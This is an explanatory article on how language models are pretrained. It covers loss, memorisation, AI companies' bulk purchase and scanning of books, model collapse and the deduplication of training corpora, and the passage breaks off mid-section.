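# Rare books as pretraining data, and what repetition does to a language model's memory

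## How a language model is trained on text

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Their developers begin with pretraining, in which software adjusts the model until it predicts a huge collection of text, the pretraining corpus, as well as it can. Most of the corpus comes from web pages, and much of the rest is computer code, scientific papers and books. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence in current AI systems comes from this simple process, and that the many later techniques mainly harness it.

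### Tokens and parameters

Before a model can process a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Apertus, a model that Swiss institutions released along with its training recipe and data pipeline, has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, equate 4,096 tokens with about 3,000 words, or about one and a third tokens per word. Common words usually take one token, while an unusual surname may take several.

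Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) ran five tokenizers over about a million volumes from Harvard Library and got totals between 248 billion and 311 billion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with strong Korean, gives the size of its training text as 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers in its comparison. Token counts from different developers are therefore only roughly comparable.

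The model is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that predicts the next token from the tokens so far. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are its parameters. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's biggest model has 1.6 trillion, but uses only 49 billion of them to process any one token. Everything a model learns in pretraining is stored in its parameters. It has no separate library of documents to consult unless someone connects it to one afterwards.

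### Loss

At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0 bits if the model gave that token a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability was one half, and about 10 bits if it was one thousandth. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. A model that spread its probability evenly over the Apertus vocabulary would have a loss of 17 bits on every token.

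Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "really" a probability of 1/64 after "I", gives "like" 1/4 after "I really", and gives "chocolate" 1/128 after "I really like". Those tokens cost 6, 2 and 7 bits, an average of 5. For a text of N tokens the formula is

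loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all tokens, of log P(token | the tokens before it)

Developers normally measure loss with natural logarithms, in units called nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. A 3-billion-parameter test version of Apertus reached a loss of 1.843 nats per token after training on 100 billion tokens. That is about 2.7 bits per token, the same loss as a model that gives every correct token a probability of about 16 per cent. A standard design of the same size ended at 1.906 nats. Despite the small gap in loss, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that their version needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens to reach the standard design's final loss.

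Developers judge a model's general ability by measuring its loss on text kept out of training, since a model could score well on its training text by memorising it. OpenAI does this with code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Researchers can also use held-out text to detect memory. If a model's loss on a passage from its training corpus is much lower than its loss on similar text it never trained on, the model has retained something of the passage.

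### One training step

Training consists of one operation, which software repeats hundreds of thousands of times or more. It takes a batch of text from the corpus, has the model predict every token in the batch from the tokens before it, and averages the losses. By calculus it then works out, for each parameter, how much the average loss would rise or fall if that parameter were slightly larger. This gives one slope per parameter, and the full list of slopes is the gradient. Finally the software moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

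new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. Real training runs add refinements to this basic rule. The software that trained Apertus blended each gradient with running averages of earlier ones. It also capped the gradient's overall size, and the cap took effect at almost every step.

The 70-billion-parameter Apertus trained for 1.1 million steps, with batches of 8.4 million tokens at first and 16.8 million later. DeepSeek-AI used batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. A book rarely fits into a single training sequence. Apertus was pretrained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a book of 100,000 tokens would be split into about 25 pieces. DeepSeek-AI also started with sequences of about 4,000 tokens, but lengthened them in stages to a million.

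Each training step makes one change to the parameters for all the millions of tokens in the batch. The step doesn't store the text, so a passage leaves behind only its effect on the parameters. The parameters couldn't hold the whole corpus anyway. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 for each of its parameters. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, and with a loss of 2.7 bits per token, it can compress the text to about that many bits per token. Even then, the corpus would take up roughly 500 bits per parameter, and each parameter is only a 16-bit number. A model must therefore lose most of the detail of what it reads, and what it keeps depends partly on how often the text is repeated.

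### How often a model reads a text, and how long a book is

One pass through the whole training data is an epoch. Small machine-learning models often train for dozens of epochs, but large language models train for about one. DeepSeek-AI assembled a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and trained its largest model on 33 trillion.

The token counts for Apertus allow a closer estimate of how often training uses each page. Its developers divided training into five stages, each with its own mixture of sources. The first stage used 5 trillion of about 8.6 trillion available tokens, a little under 60%. Each later stage used between a third and a half of the data available to it. If the software drew on every source in proportion to its size, it used a typical web page in a major language other than English about 1.3 times over the first three stages. The best tenth of those pages stayed in the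 mixture to the end and were used about 2.4 times. English pages found only in a collection used in the second and third stages were used 0.8 times on average, so many of them were never used. "About once" is a fair summary for web text, with some variation.

Each use of a text in training is called an exposure. Because developers make only about one pass over the corpus, a text gets roughly as many exposures as it has copies there. A press release that appears on 50 websites gets about 50 exposures if nobody removes the copies, while a text with a single copy gets one.

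A book is much longer than a typical web page but makes up a tiny share of a training corpus. The Harvard volumes that Cargnelutti and colleagues processed, many of them from the nineteenth century, average 367 pages and about 231,000 tokens, as counted with OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer. The 6,000 books in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) are shorter, at roughly 65,000 tokens each. A 100,000-token book would make up about one part in 320 million of DeepSeek-AI's corpus. Even the 983,004 Harvard volumes in the public domain, which total 242 billion tokens, would make up less than 1 per cent of it.

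### Remembering the words and remembering the facts

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it on example answers and graded attempts to produce an assistant model that follows instructions and answers questions. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, and the later training lets it access that knowledge.

People say a model "remembers" its training text in two senses. For example, an old county history might contain the sentence "The great mill at Aldercote burned to the ground on the eve of the harvest fair in 1803." If a model is given the first half of that sentence and produces the rest word for word, it shows verbatim memorisation. If it outputs "1803" when asked for the year of the fire, it shows fact recall, whatever wording it learned the date from.

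Reproducing a passage and recalling a fact from it make different demands on a model. To reproduce a passage, the model must get every token right in a row. Suppose it picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. If the right token has a probability of 50 per cent at every point in a 50-token passage, the chance of getting the whole passage is about one in a thousand trillion. At 99 per cent, the chance is about 60 per cent. A fact such as a date is only a few tokens long, so it is much easier in that respect. But a question usually shares little wording with the text that stated the fact, so the model has to produce the answer without the words that preceded it in training.

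Researchers test a model's memory for wording separately from its memory for information. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted texts in the training data of a family of models built to study memorisation. To test memory for wording, they planted passages from books. They also took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and planted one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, to check whether a model favoured the exact version from its training. To test memory for information, they planted made-up biographies, each with nine attributes such as a nationality and a birthday, and questions and answers from existing tests. Part of their interest was legal, since copyright generally protects the way an author expresses a fact but not the fact itself.

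A model can be trained not to memorise exact wording while keeping its general ability. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus with a "goldfish loss", which skips about 2 per cent of tokens, so the model is not trained to predict them. They inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books, into the training data. Apertus largely failed to reproduce these passages even after 128 exposures, and the method barely affected benchmark scores. This is good evidence that the method limits memorisation of wording, but weaker evidence about its effect on learning facts, because the benchmarks draw on knowledge from the whole corpus and do not test what the inserted passages said.

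Fact recall also depends on how many parameters a model has. DeepSeek-AI trained two base models on almost the same amount of text, one with 284 billion parameters and one with 1.6 trillion. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the smaller model scored 30.1 per cent and the larger 55.2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, they scored almost the same, at 88.7 and 90.1. DeepSeek-AI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge tests to its size. A plausible explanation is that both models can store what the corpus covers often, and the extra parameters mostly help with things it mentions rarely, though these scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

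Language models remember best what their training text repeats. A book with no other copy in the corpus gets about one exposure, as one part in several hundred million of the text, yet developers pay for such books. Newkey-Burden (2026), in *AI companies are destroying rare books*, reports that anonymous buyers have asked antiquarian booksellers for thousands of obscure titles. In a radio interview, *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books*, Ryan, Summers and Yu (2026) discuss a shipment of rare books that ended up at an Amazon warehouse for AI training.

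## What makes a book rare as training data

A bookseller calls a book rare when few copies survive and collectors want them. A developer needs only one copy to scan, so the number of other copies doesn't affect what a model learns from the text. News reports about AI training use "rare" for several properties, and a book can have one without the others.

### Four kinds of scarcity

To a bookseller, a rare book is one with few physical copies. That scarcity affects its price and whether a buyer can find it, but the text of a printing with almost no surviving copies can still be all over the web.

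Scarcity of access means that no crawler, a program that follows links across the web and downloads what it finds, can reach a digital copy. This includes books that nobody has scanned and books that exist only as paid e-books or in closed archives. *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vast majority of books have no digital form. It adds that money alone can't solve this, because most books still in copyright are out of print and it is often hard to find out who holds the rights.

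A book's content is scarce, in the sense that matters for training, when no other document in the corpus repeats it. This depends on the corpus as much as on the book. A small example comes from a lawsuit by three authors against Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and later bought millions of print books. It bought and scanned all nine of the books in the case, but its pirated collections already held six of them, in up to five copies each, so the purchases added new text for only three. For more obscure books the overlap was probably smaller.

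A book's wording can also be rarer than the information in it. The sentences of a scholarly book may exist nowhere else, while its main findings also appear in the author's articles and in reviews.

Finally, a text may be valuable because a person certainly wrote it. Text is usually assumed to be human-written if it dates from before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A printed book is good evidence of its text's date because nobody can revise the copy afterwards, whereas the owner of a web page can rewrite it at any time. An archived crawl of the web from 2021 gives much the same assurance. An early date is not an absolute guarantee, however, since in 2019 Springer Nature published *Lithium-Ion Batteries*, a research survey compiled by software.

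A physically scarce book can be common as training data. Collectors pay a great deal for a first edition of *Pride and Prejudice*, but the novel is free on many websites, so a developer who scanned the first edition would gain almost nothing. Anyone can order a copy of an academic monograph from 2020, but the publisher usually sells the full text only to subscribers and libraries, so most of it is off the open web. A local history that someone printed privately in 1890 and nobody has scanned, like the county history with the Aldercote mill fire, is scarce both in print and online, although a newspaper may have reported the fire too.

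| Book | Few surviving copies | Out of a crawler's reach | Content repeated nowhere else | Certainly written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition of a famous novel | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Academic monograph from 2020 | No | Mostly | Wording yes, findings partly | Almost certainly |
| Unscanned local history from 1890 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Little-known novel from 2025, sold as an e-book | No | Yes, unless pirated | Yes | No |

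### How many books exist, and how many are digital

In 2010 Google's engineers merged library and publisher catalogues and counted about 130 million books. They counted the hardback and the paperback of the same text as two books, so the number of distinct texts was lower. If publishers have added about two million titles a year since then, the total is now around 160 million.

Google has the largest collection of scans, which Tarkowski and colleagues put at 40 million books, or about a quarter of the estimated total. Many of the books came from partnerships with libraries. Other digitisation projects have scanned many of the same library books, so they may not raise the share by much.

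Crawlers can reach far fewer of these books. Google shows only short extracts from most books still in copyright. Pirate libraries are the largest source of complete modern books. The seven million copies that Anthropic took from them are less than 5 per cent of 160 million, even counting duplicates.

At 100,000 tokens each, the 120 million unscanned books would come to 12 trillion tokens, more than a third of the corpus that DeepSeek-AI assembled. This is an upper estimate, because many of them are other editions of texts that Google has already scanned. The cost of scanning them would be high but not prohibitive. Tarkowski and colleagues cite an estimate that Google spent $400 million on its first 25 million books, or $16 each. At that price, scanning 120 million would cost about $1.9 billion, not counting the price of the books.

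### Project Panama

Anthropic's purchases are the best documented, because the lawsuit brought its internal papers into court. In February 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the talks lapse. His team then approached distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk.

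The court found that Anthropic spent many millions of dollars buying millions of books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and threw the paper away, leaving a searchable PDF of each book. The Washington Post reported in January 2026, citing case documents, that Anthropic called this work Project Panama. Washington Monthly (2026) quotes one of the documents, which described an effort to "destructively scan" every book in the world and added that Anthropic did not want the work to be known.

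Judge William Alsup held that scanning the books was fair use, meaning that US copyright law allows it without the author's permission, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. He also held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

The court papers cover good writing more than rarity. Anthropic came to value books most for their well-organised facts and for prose that "an editor would approve of". It also trained on far fewer books than it bought. Two subsets of the scanned books, each a fraction of the whole, went into the training data of two models.

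In August 2024 Turvey confirmed to Wonder Book, a bulk bookseller, that "less common books are a great place to start", which is one sign that Anthropic looked for less common titles. Faktyoxla, an Azerbaijani fact-checking site, published the exchange and noted that it is unclear how uncommon the books had to be. To a bulk seller of used books, the phrase may mean anything other than bestsellers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that none of the company's programmes acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books, as Sataua (2026) reported in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*. Both statements can be true if "rare" means physically scarce and "less common" means hard to find in a corpus.

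### Amazon's warehouse

*We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media, describes an order for around 1,000 books that a bookseller received through the online marketplace Biblio. Marketplaces of this kind keep buyers anonymous. The bookseller hid an Apple AirTag in one of the books, which travelled from California to a distribution warehouse in Wisconsin, stayed there for about two weeks and then went by road to an Amazon site in Las Vegas. Amazon said that it buys books to develop and improve its products and services. Employees said that they destroy the books by cutting off the bindings so that they can scan the pages faster.

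*Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (Maiberg, 2026) gives a fuller account from a later interview with one of these employees. The stock included new books still in their wrapping, library discards, German and Russian titles, whole pallets of Japanese books, and documents presented to the British Parliament. The employee had heard that staff at the next station scanned the barcodes to see which books Amazon needed and to remove duplicates. One day the employee's team separated out the duplicates and unwanted books and were told these would go back to the vendors.

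If that description is right, Amazon considered a book useful when it didn't already have that edition, regardless of how scarce the physical book was. A barcode check is a crude test of content because it would pass a new paperback of a novel that Amazon had already scanned in hardback. It also can't be used on books printed before barcodes existed.

### Brokers and the list of 3,001 titles

Much less is certain about the middlemen between the shops and the AI companies. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, which runs a large database of books, was offering to buy printed books in bulk for AI developers. Its sales page described books as knowledge "structured in a way no web crawl can replicate", and the orders on offer ranged from 1,000 to a million books. ISBNdb then removed the page and told Fortune that it had never launched the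 service, or bought or scanned books for AI companies.

Booksellers in several countries have named another buyer, the Canadian company Zoom Books, which describes itself as a book recycler. *Les livres rares, nouvelle matière première pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Desneuf, 2026) collects some of their accounts. A shop near Barcelona received seven orders from one buyer within a minute. A German bookseller noticed that Zoom Books always ordered between three and five in the morning, which suggests that software was placing the orders. The titles included Catalan political tracts, Bulgarian textbooks and 50-year-old conference proceedings, most of which would have few readers in North America. Zoom Books declined to identify its customers and denied that it scans or destroys books. The titles fit a buyer looking for text missing from the web, but they don't show who that buyer is.

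The most detailed evidence of what a buyer wanted is a spreadsheet of 3,001 titles. In the summer of 2026, a company called 2077AI emailed Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem in the Netherlands, asking him to supply the books and estimate the cost of shipping them to China. De Vries took the email for spam. Other Dutch dealers received the same request. Sataua, who saw the spreadsheet, found that most of the titles dated from 2020 and 2021 and came from academic publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley, Routledge and Oxford University Press. They covered subjects such as business, engineering and medicine.

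These books are not rare in the collector's sense. The list identified them by ISBN, a system that dates from around 1970, so the request was not for early printed books. Like the 2020 monograph in the table, they are easy to buy, mostly absent from the open web, and published in the last few years before ChatGPT. A developer filling gaps in a corpus would probably want such books, but that purpose is an inference, because the email never mentioned AI and 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions.

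### Have companies destroyed the last copies of any books?

Court findings establish that Anthropic's contractors destroyed the books they scanned, in very large numbers. Employees' testimony and a tracked parcel support the same conclusion about Amazon. The claim that companies have destroyed the last surviving copies of some books has much weaker support.

*Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that very few copies survive of some of the scanned volumes, but its only source for this was booksellers whom 404 Media had interviewed. Booksellers can judge how scarce the books they sold were, but they usually don't know who bought them or what happened to them next. *Rare book dealers fear tech firms are destroying obscure editions* (NL Times, 2026) described the purpose of the purchases as alleged.

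The journalist Alex Reisner examined the viral claims for The Atlantic. According to Washington Monthly's summary of his article, the destroyed books included technical and academic titles that were rare only in the sense of being out of print. An out-of-print textbook may sit in hundreds of libraries. Nobody has proved or ruled out that last copies were lost, but the known purchases make it look unlikely that more than a small share of the books were last copies. Anthropic made its own catalogue of the books it bought, and comparing it with the holdings of the world's libraries would show how many of those books are physically scarce.

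Booksellers have reason for mixed feelings about the buyers. One New York bookseller told Edwards (2026, *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores*) that the sales had been a windfall that helped the business survive and kept two assistants employed.

### Libraries that open their collections

Developers can also get unusual books without cutting them up. In June 2025 Harvard released nearly one million public-domain volumes that Cargnelutti and colleagues had prepared. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the collection has 394 million scanned pages in 254 languages, and fewer than half of the volumes are in English. One of the oldest works is a Korean painter's handwritten thoughts on growing flowers and trees, from the 1400s.

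Google began scanning these volumes in 2006, but AI developers could not download the digital copies until the release almost two decades later. Many of the titles are also physically scarce, existing only in the stacks of major libraries, according to Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild. The scanning left the books intact. The collection is useful, but it contains many discredited scientific and medical theories, along with racist and colonial writing.

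Other libraries are making similar arrangements. OpenAI gave $50 million to a group of research institutions that includes Oxford's Bodleian Library, which is digitising rare texts. The Boston Public Library is scanning French-language newspapers that Quebec immigrants once read in New England. It told OpenAI that anything it digitised would be open to everyone. Text that every developer can download gives none of them a commercial advantage. Anthropic's scans stay inside the company, as far as the court could tell, so a rival that wants the same book has to find and scan another copy.

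The purchases continue alongside these releases because of copyright, which typically lasts 95 years in the United States. Libraries can freely release only books published up to about 1930, so a developer that wants an out-of-print book published between about 1930 and 2020 usually has to buy a copy.

### Are old books valuable because AI did not write them?

Sellers of old books have advertised the books' age to AI companies. ISBNdb promised on its page that books from before the era of language models were free of AI-generated text and of "data poisoning", the traps that some creators hide in their work to sabotage models. AI-generated text is a concern because of model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models.

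The best-known experiment is by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new training text, trained the next model only on that text, and repeated the cycle. The models' loss on real Wikipedia text rose. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

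When each model is trained on text sampled from the previous one, rare content disappears first, while common knowledge stays mostly intact. Suppose one text in a million mentions the Aldercote fire, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million texts. The chance that none of them mentions the fire is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. If none does, a model trained only on those texts can't learn about it. A fact found in one text in a thousand is practically certain to appear in the million texts.

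But the experiment threw away the human text after the first generation, which developers have no reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the original data in the mixture, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) made this the centre of their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They compared replacing the old data at each generation with adding the new synthetic data to it. In a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could calculate both outcomes exactly. If E is the error of the first model, which trained on real data, then after n generations the errors are:

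with replacement: n × E

with accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if synthetic data replaces the earlier data, but only about 1.55 times if it is added to the earlier data. In the second case, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the original, however long the process runs. Similarly, the loss of small language models trained on children's stories climbed when synthetic stories replaced the real ones and stayed fairly steady when the real stories remained.

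Accumulation prevents a runaway decline, but synthetic text can still do harm. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) analysed regression models trained on a fixed mixture of real and lower-quality synthetic data, and found that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can be enough to stop larger training sets from improving the model. This is compatible with the accumulation result, because errors can stay bounded even when more data stops helping. Both results depend on the quality of the synthetic text. Developers who deliberately use models to rewrite documents select and check the results, unlike those who collect whatever the web contains.

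So the sellers are partly right, but they exaggerate how much a book's age matters. Keeping human text in the mixture protects a model, and a developer can take that text from any source it collected before late 2022, including old web crawls that cost far less than printed books. A publication date is most useful for choosing among recent books. An academic title from 2021 was almost certainly written by a person, but for one from 2025 a developer would have to judge from the text itself or trust the publisher.

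## Duplicate text: its kinds, its removal and its cost

Much of the text on the web is repeated, unlike the text of a unique book. News sites reprint the same agency stories, shops copy descriptions from manufacturers, and Common Crawl, the public archive from which most open corpora come, downloads many pages again each time it crawls the web. Developers remove much of this duplication before training. The duplicates they leave in determine how often a text appears in training, and some of them make the model worse at predicting everything else.

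### Kinds of duplicate

An exact duplicate matches another document character for character. The most common ones are often machine-made. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a survey of training corpora, found one text, a nearly empty database entry for a plant name, 213,922 times in the RedPajama corpus.

A near duplicate differs from another document only by small edits. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two flight adverts with the same wording except for the country, the months, the airports and the number of flights a week.

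A repeated passage is text, such as a menu, a copyright notice or a quotation, that appears in otherwise different documents. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a web corpus of 360 million documents.

A restatement gives the same fact in other words. "In 1803 fire consumed the mill at Aldercote, the night before the harvest fair" restates the sentence from the county history but shares no run of five words with it. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) note in *FictionalQA* that it is very hard to count how often a fact appears in training.

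### How developers find duplicates

To find exact duplicates, software computes a hash of each document, a short number that depends on every character. Identical documents have identical hashes, so the software keeps one document for each hash. This takes little compute, but it misses near-duplicates, such as two pages that differ only in a date.

Finding repeated passages takes more work, because a passage can start anywhere. The software joins the whole corpus into one long sequence and sorts all its suffixes. A suffix is everything from some position to the end, so the suffixes of "banana" in alphabetical order are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Any string that occurs twice, such as "ana", begins two suffixes (here "ana" and "anana"), and sorting puts those suffixes together. Comparing each suffix with the next one in the sorted list therefore finds every repeat. Lee and colleagues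 looked for matches of at least 50 tokens and removed the repeated passage from one of the two documents.

The sorted list, called a suffix array, needs 8 bytes per token, or 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens. Developers usually split a large corpus into parts, called shards, and search each one separately, so the software never compares copies in different shards.

MinHash is the standard method for finding near duplicates. It starts by listing the distinct five-word sequences on each page. The similarity of two pages is the number of sequences they share, divided by the total number of distinct sequences across both. Suppose a page of 104 words has 100 distinct five-word sequences, and another page is a copy with four widely spaced words changed. Each changed word belongs to five sequences, so 20 of the 100 sequences change. The pages then share 80 of 120 distinct sequences, so their similarity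 is only 0.67, even though 96 per cent of their words are the same.

A corpus of a billion pages has about 500 million billion pairs of pages, too many to compare directly, so MinHash reduces each page to a short signature. A hash function assigns a number to every five-word sequence, and the software records the smallest number on each page. In the example, each of the 120 sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two pages record the same minimum only if that sequence is one of the 80 they share. The chance of this is 80/120, which equals the pages' similarity. Repeating the step with many hash functions gives each page a list of minimums, which is its signature.

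Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 hash functions to build FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They divided each page's 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agreed in at least one group. The software can look up identical groups without comparing every pair. For two pages with similarity s,

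chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The chance of catching a pair is about 43 per cent for the pages in the example, 77 per cent at a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8 per cent at 0.85. If pages A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other. The software then keeps one page from each cluster at random. Lee and colleagues used a stricter version, which would catch the example pair only about 13 per cent of the time. They then checked each candidate pair by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other.

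### How much of a corpus is duplicate

Lee and colleagues ran both of their methods on four English corpora. Two of these, C4 and RealNews, had already been deduplicated with simpler methods.

| Corpus | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| LM1B (single sentences of news commentary) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
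| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The share of duplicate text is far larger when a corpus combines many crawls. Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls after basic filtering. Removing near duplicates within each crawl left 20 trillion, and removing them across all the crawls left 4 trillion, or 11 per cent. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent cut FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion by deduplicating whole documents.

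Deduplicating a corpus in separate shards misses many duplicates. *DataComp-LM* (2024) rebuilt the web corpus RefinedWeb with deduplication in 16 shards, then searched the result as a whole and identified 45 per cent of its two billion documents as removable duplicates. Separate corpora also overlap. *Zyda* (2024) merged several corpora and found that about 90 million documents in the Pile had duplicates. Only 35 per cent of those duplicates were in the Pile itself.

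### A novel quoted on ten thousand pages

Document-level filters can't remove a quotation that appears on many different pages. Suppose ten thousand pages quote the same 100 words of a famous novel, each with its own commentary, and each page has 1,000 distinct five-word sequences, 96 of them from the quotation. Any two pages then have a similarity of 96/1,904, or 0.05, and FineWeb's filter would match them with a probability of about six in ten billion. Ten thousand pages make about 50 million pairs, so the filter would most likely not match even one. All the pages should stay in the corpus, because their commentary differs, but the quoted passage then gets up to ten thousand exposures. The same filter cuts full copies of the novel down to one or a few, so its less popular chapters get almost as few exposures as a unique book.

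Wang and colleagues measured how much repetition of this kind remained in a corpus that they had already deduplicated by document. Lines that occurred once made up 54.2 per cent of the text, lines that occurred two to four times made up 21.8 per cent, and lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1 per cent. The team inspected samples by hand and found that the most frequent lines were mostly menus, licence notices, advertisements and automatic messages, while the less frequent ones included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

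Their own method counts each line or sentence across the whole corpus and uses its frequency and length to decide how many copies to keep. It keeps about 12 copies of a short line that appears 33 times, but only one copy of a repeated passage of 512 characters or more. If a sentence from the novel appeared ten thousand times, the method would also keep one copy. But to avoid putting holes in documents, the software leaves any repeated stretch of under 100 characters in place, so a short famous line would survive on every page that contains it. The software also misses a quotation that an author has worked into a longer sentence.

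### The same content in other words

None of these methods detects restatements, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much of a corpus consists of them. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) offer partial evidence in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. They used a model to represent the meaning of each of about 190 million pages, from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, as a list of numbers. As they took larger samples, the typical page's closest neighbour became more similar to it. This similarity followed a regular curve up to about a million pages, but beyond ten million it rose much faster than the curve predicted.

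Whether a restatement acts as a duplicate also depends on the model. Kazdan and colleagues translated 1,000 documents into Chinese, French and German, and compared the gradients from each original and its translation. In weak models, the two gradients were often no more alike than those of unrelated English documents. In stronger models they pointed in increasingly similar directions, so training on the translation changed the parameters in much the same way as training on the original again. The researchers did not measure how much restatements harm a model, because the models they could afford to train were too small for restatements to act as duplicates. They used exact copies as a worst case instead.

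### What repetition costs in general ability

Early results favoured removing as many duplicates as possible. Lee and colleagues found that deduplication shrank corpora by up to 19 per cent, and that models trained on the deduplicated text predicted held-out text as well or better and produced memorised text about a tenth as often. They also found that about 14 per cent of the held-out documents in RealNews had a near duplicate in the training text, which distorted the measurements by rewarding models for memorising.

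Two studies then measured the harm directly, and they seemed to disagree. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the entire corpus. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. Their formula for the value of R extra passes, in units of fresh passes, was

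15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Three extra passes over the same text are worth 2.7 passes over new text, fifteen are worth 9.5, and no number of extra passes is worth more than 15. Training for four full epochs, which includes three extra passes, was therefore nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text.

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated a small part of the corpus many times. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 90 per cent were unique. When the other 10 per cent consisted of 0.1 per cent of the data repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one half its size. Copying, the ability to continue a passage that has already appeared in the prompt, suffered most. With 3 per cent of the training tokens repeated, models predicted a paragraph of *Harry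 Potter* repeated in the prompt only as well as models with a third of their parameters, while their loss on ordinary text matched that of models about 13 per cent smaller.

Later work has revised both results. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that Muennighoff and colleagues' formula underestimates the loss after many passes, because it has no way for repetition to do harm. The simplest version of their own law adds a penalty:

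penalty = P × R × (parameters ÷ unique tokens)

P is a constant fitted to the data. In the fuller version, the penalty grows more than proportionally with R, so each extra pass does more damage than the one before. Past a certain compute budget, developers with limited text do better to train a larger model for fewer passes. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the best choice under the older formula was a model of 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, which reached a loss of 2.96 nats. Under the new law, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which reached 2.88.

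### Ten per cent repeated text, a third of the compute

Hernandez and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, which overtrained the small ones and undertrained the large ones. In June 2026, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues revisited the question in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, using 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training text. They also tested ratios from a quarter of that to four times as high.

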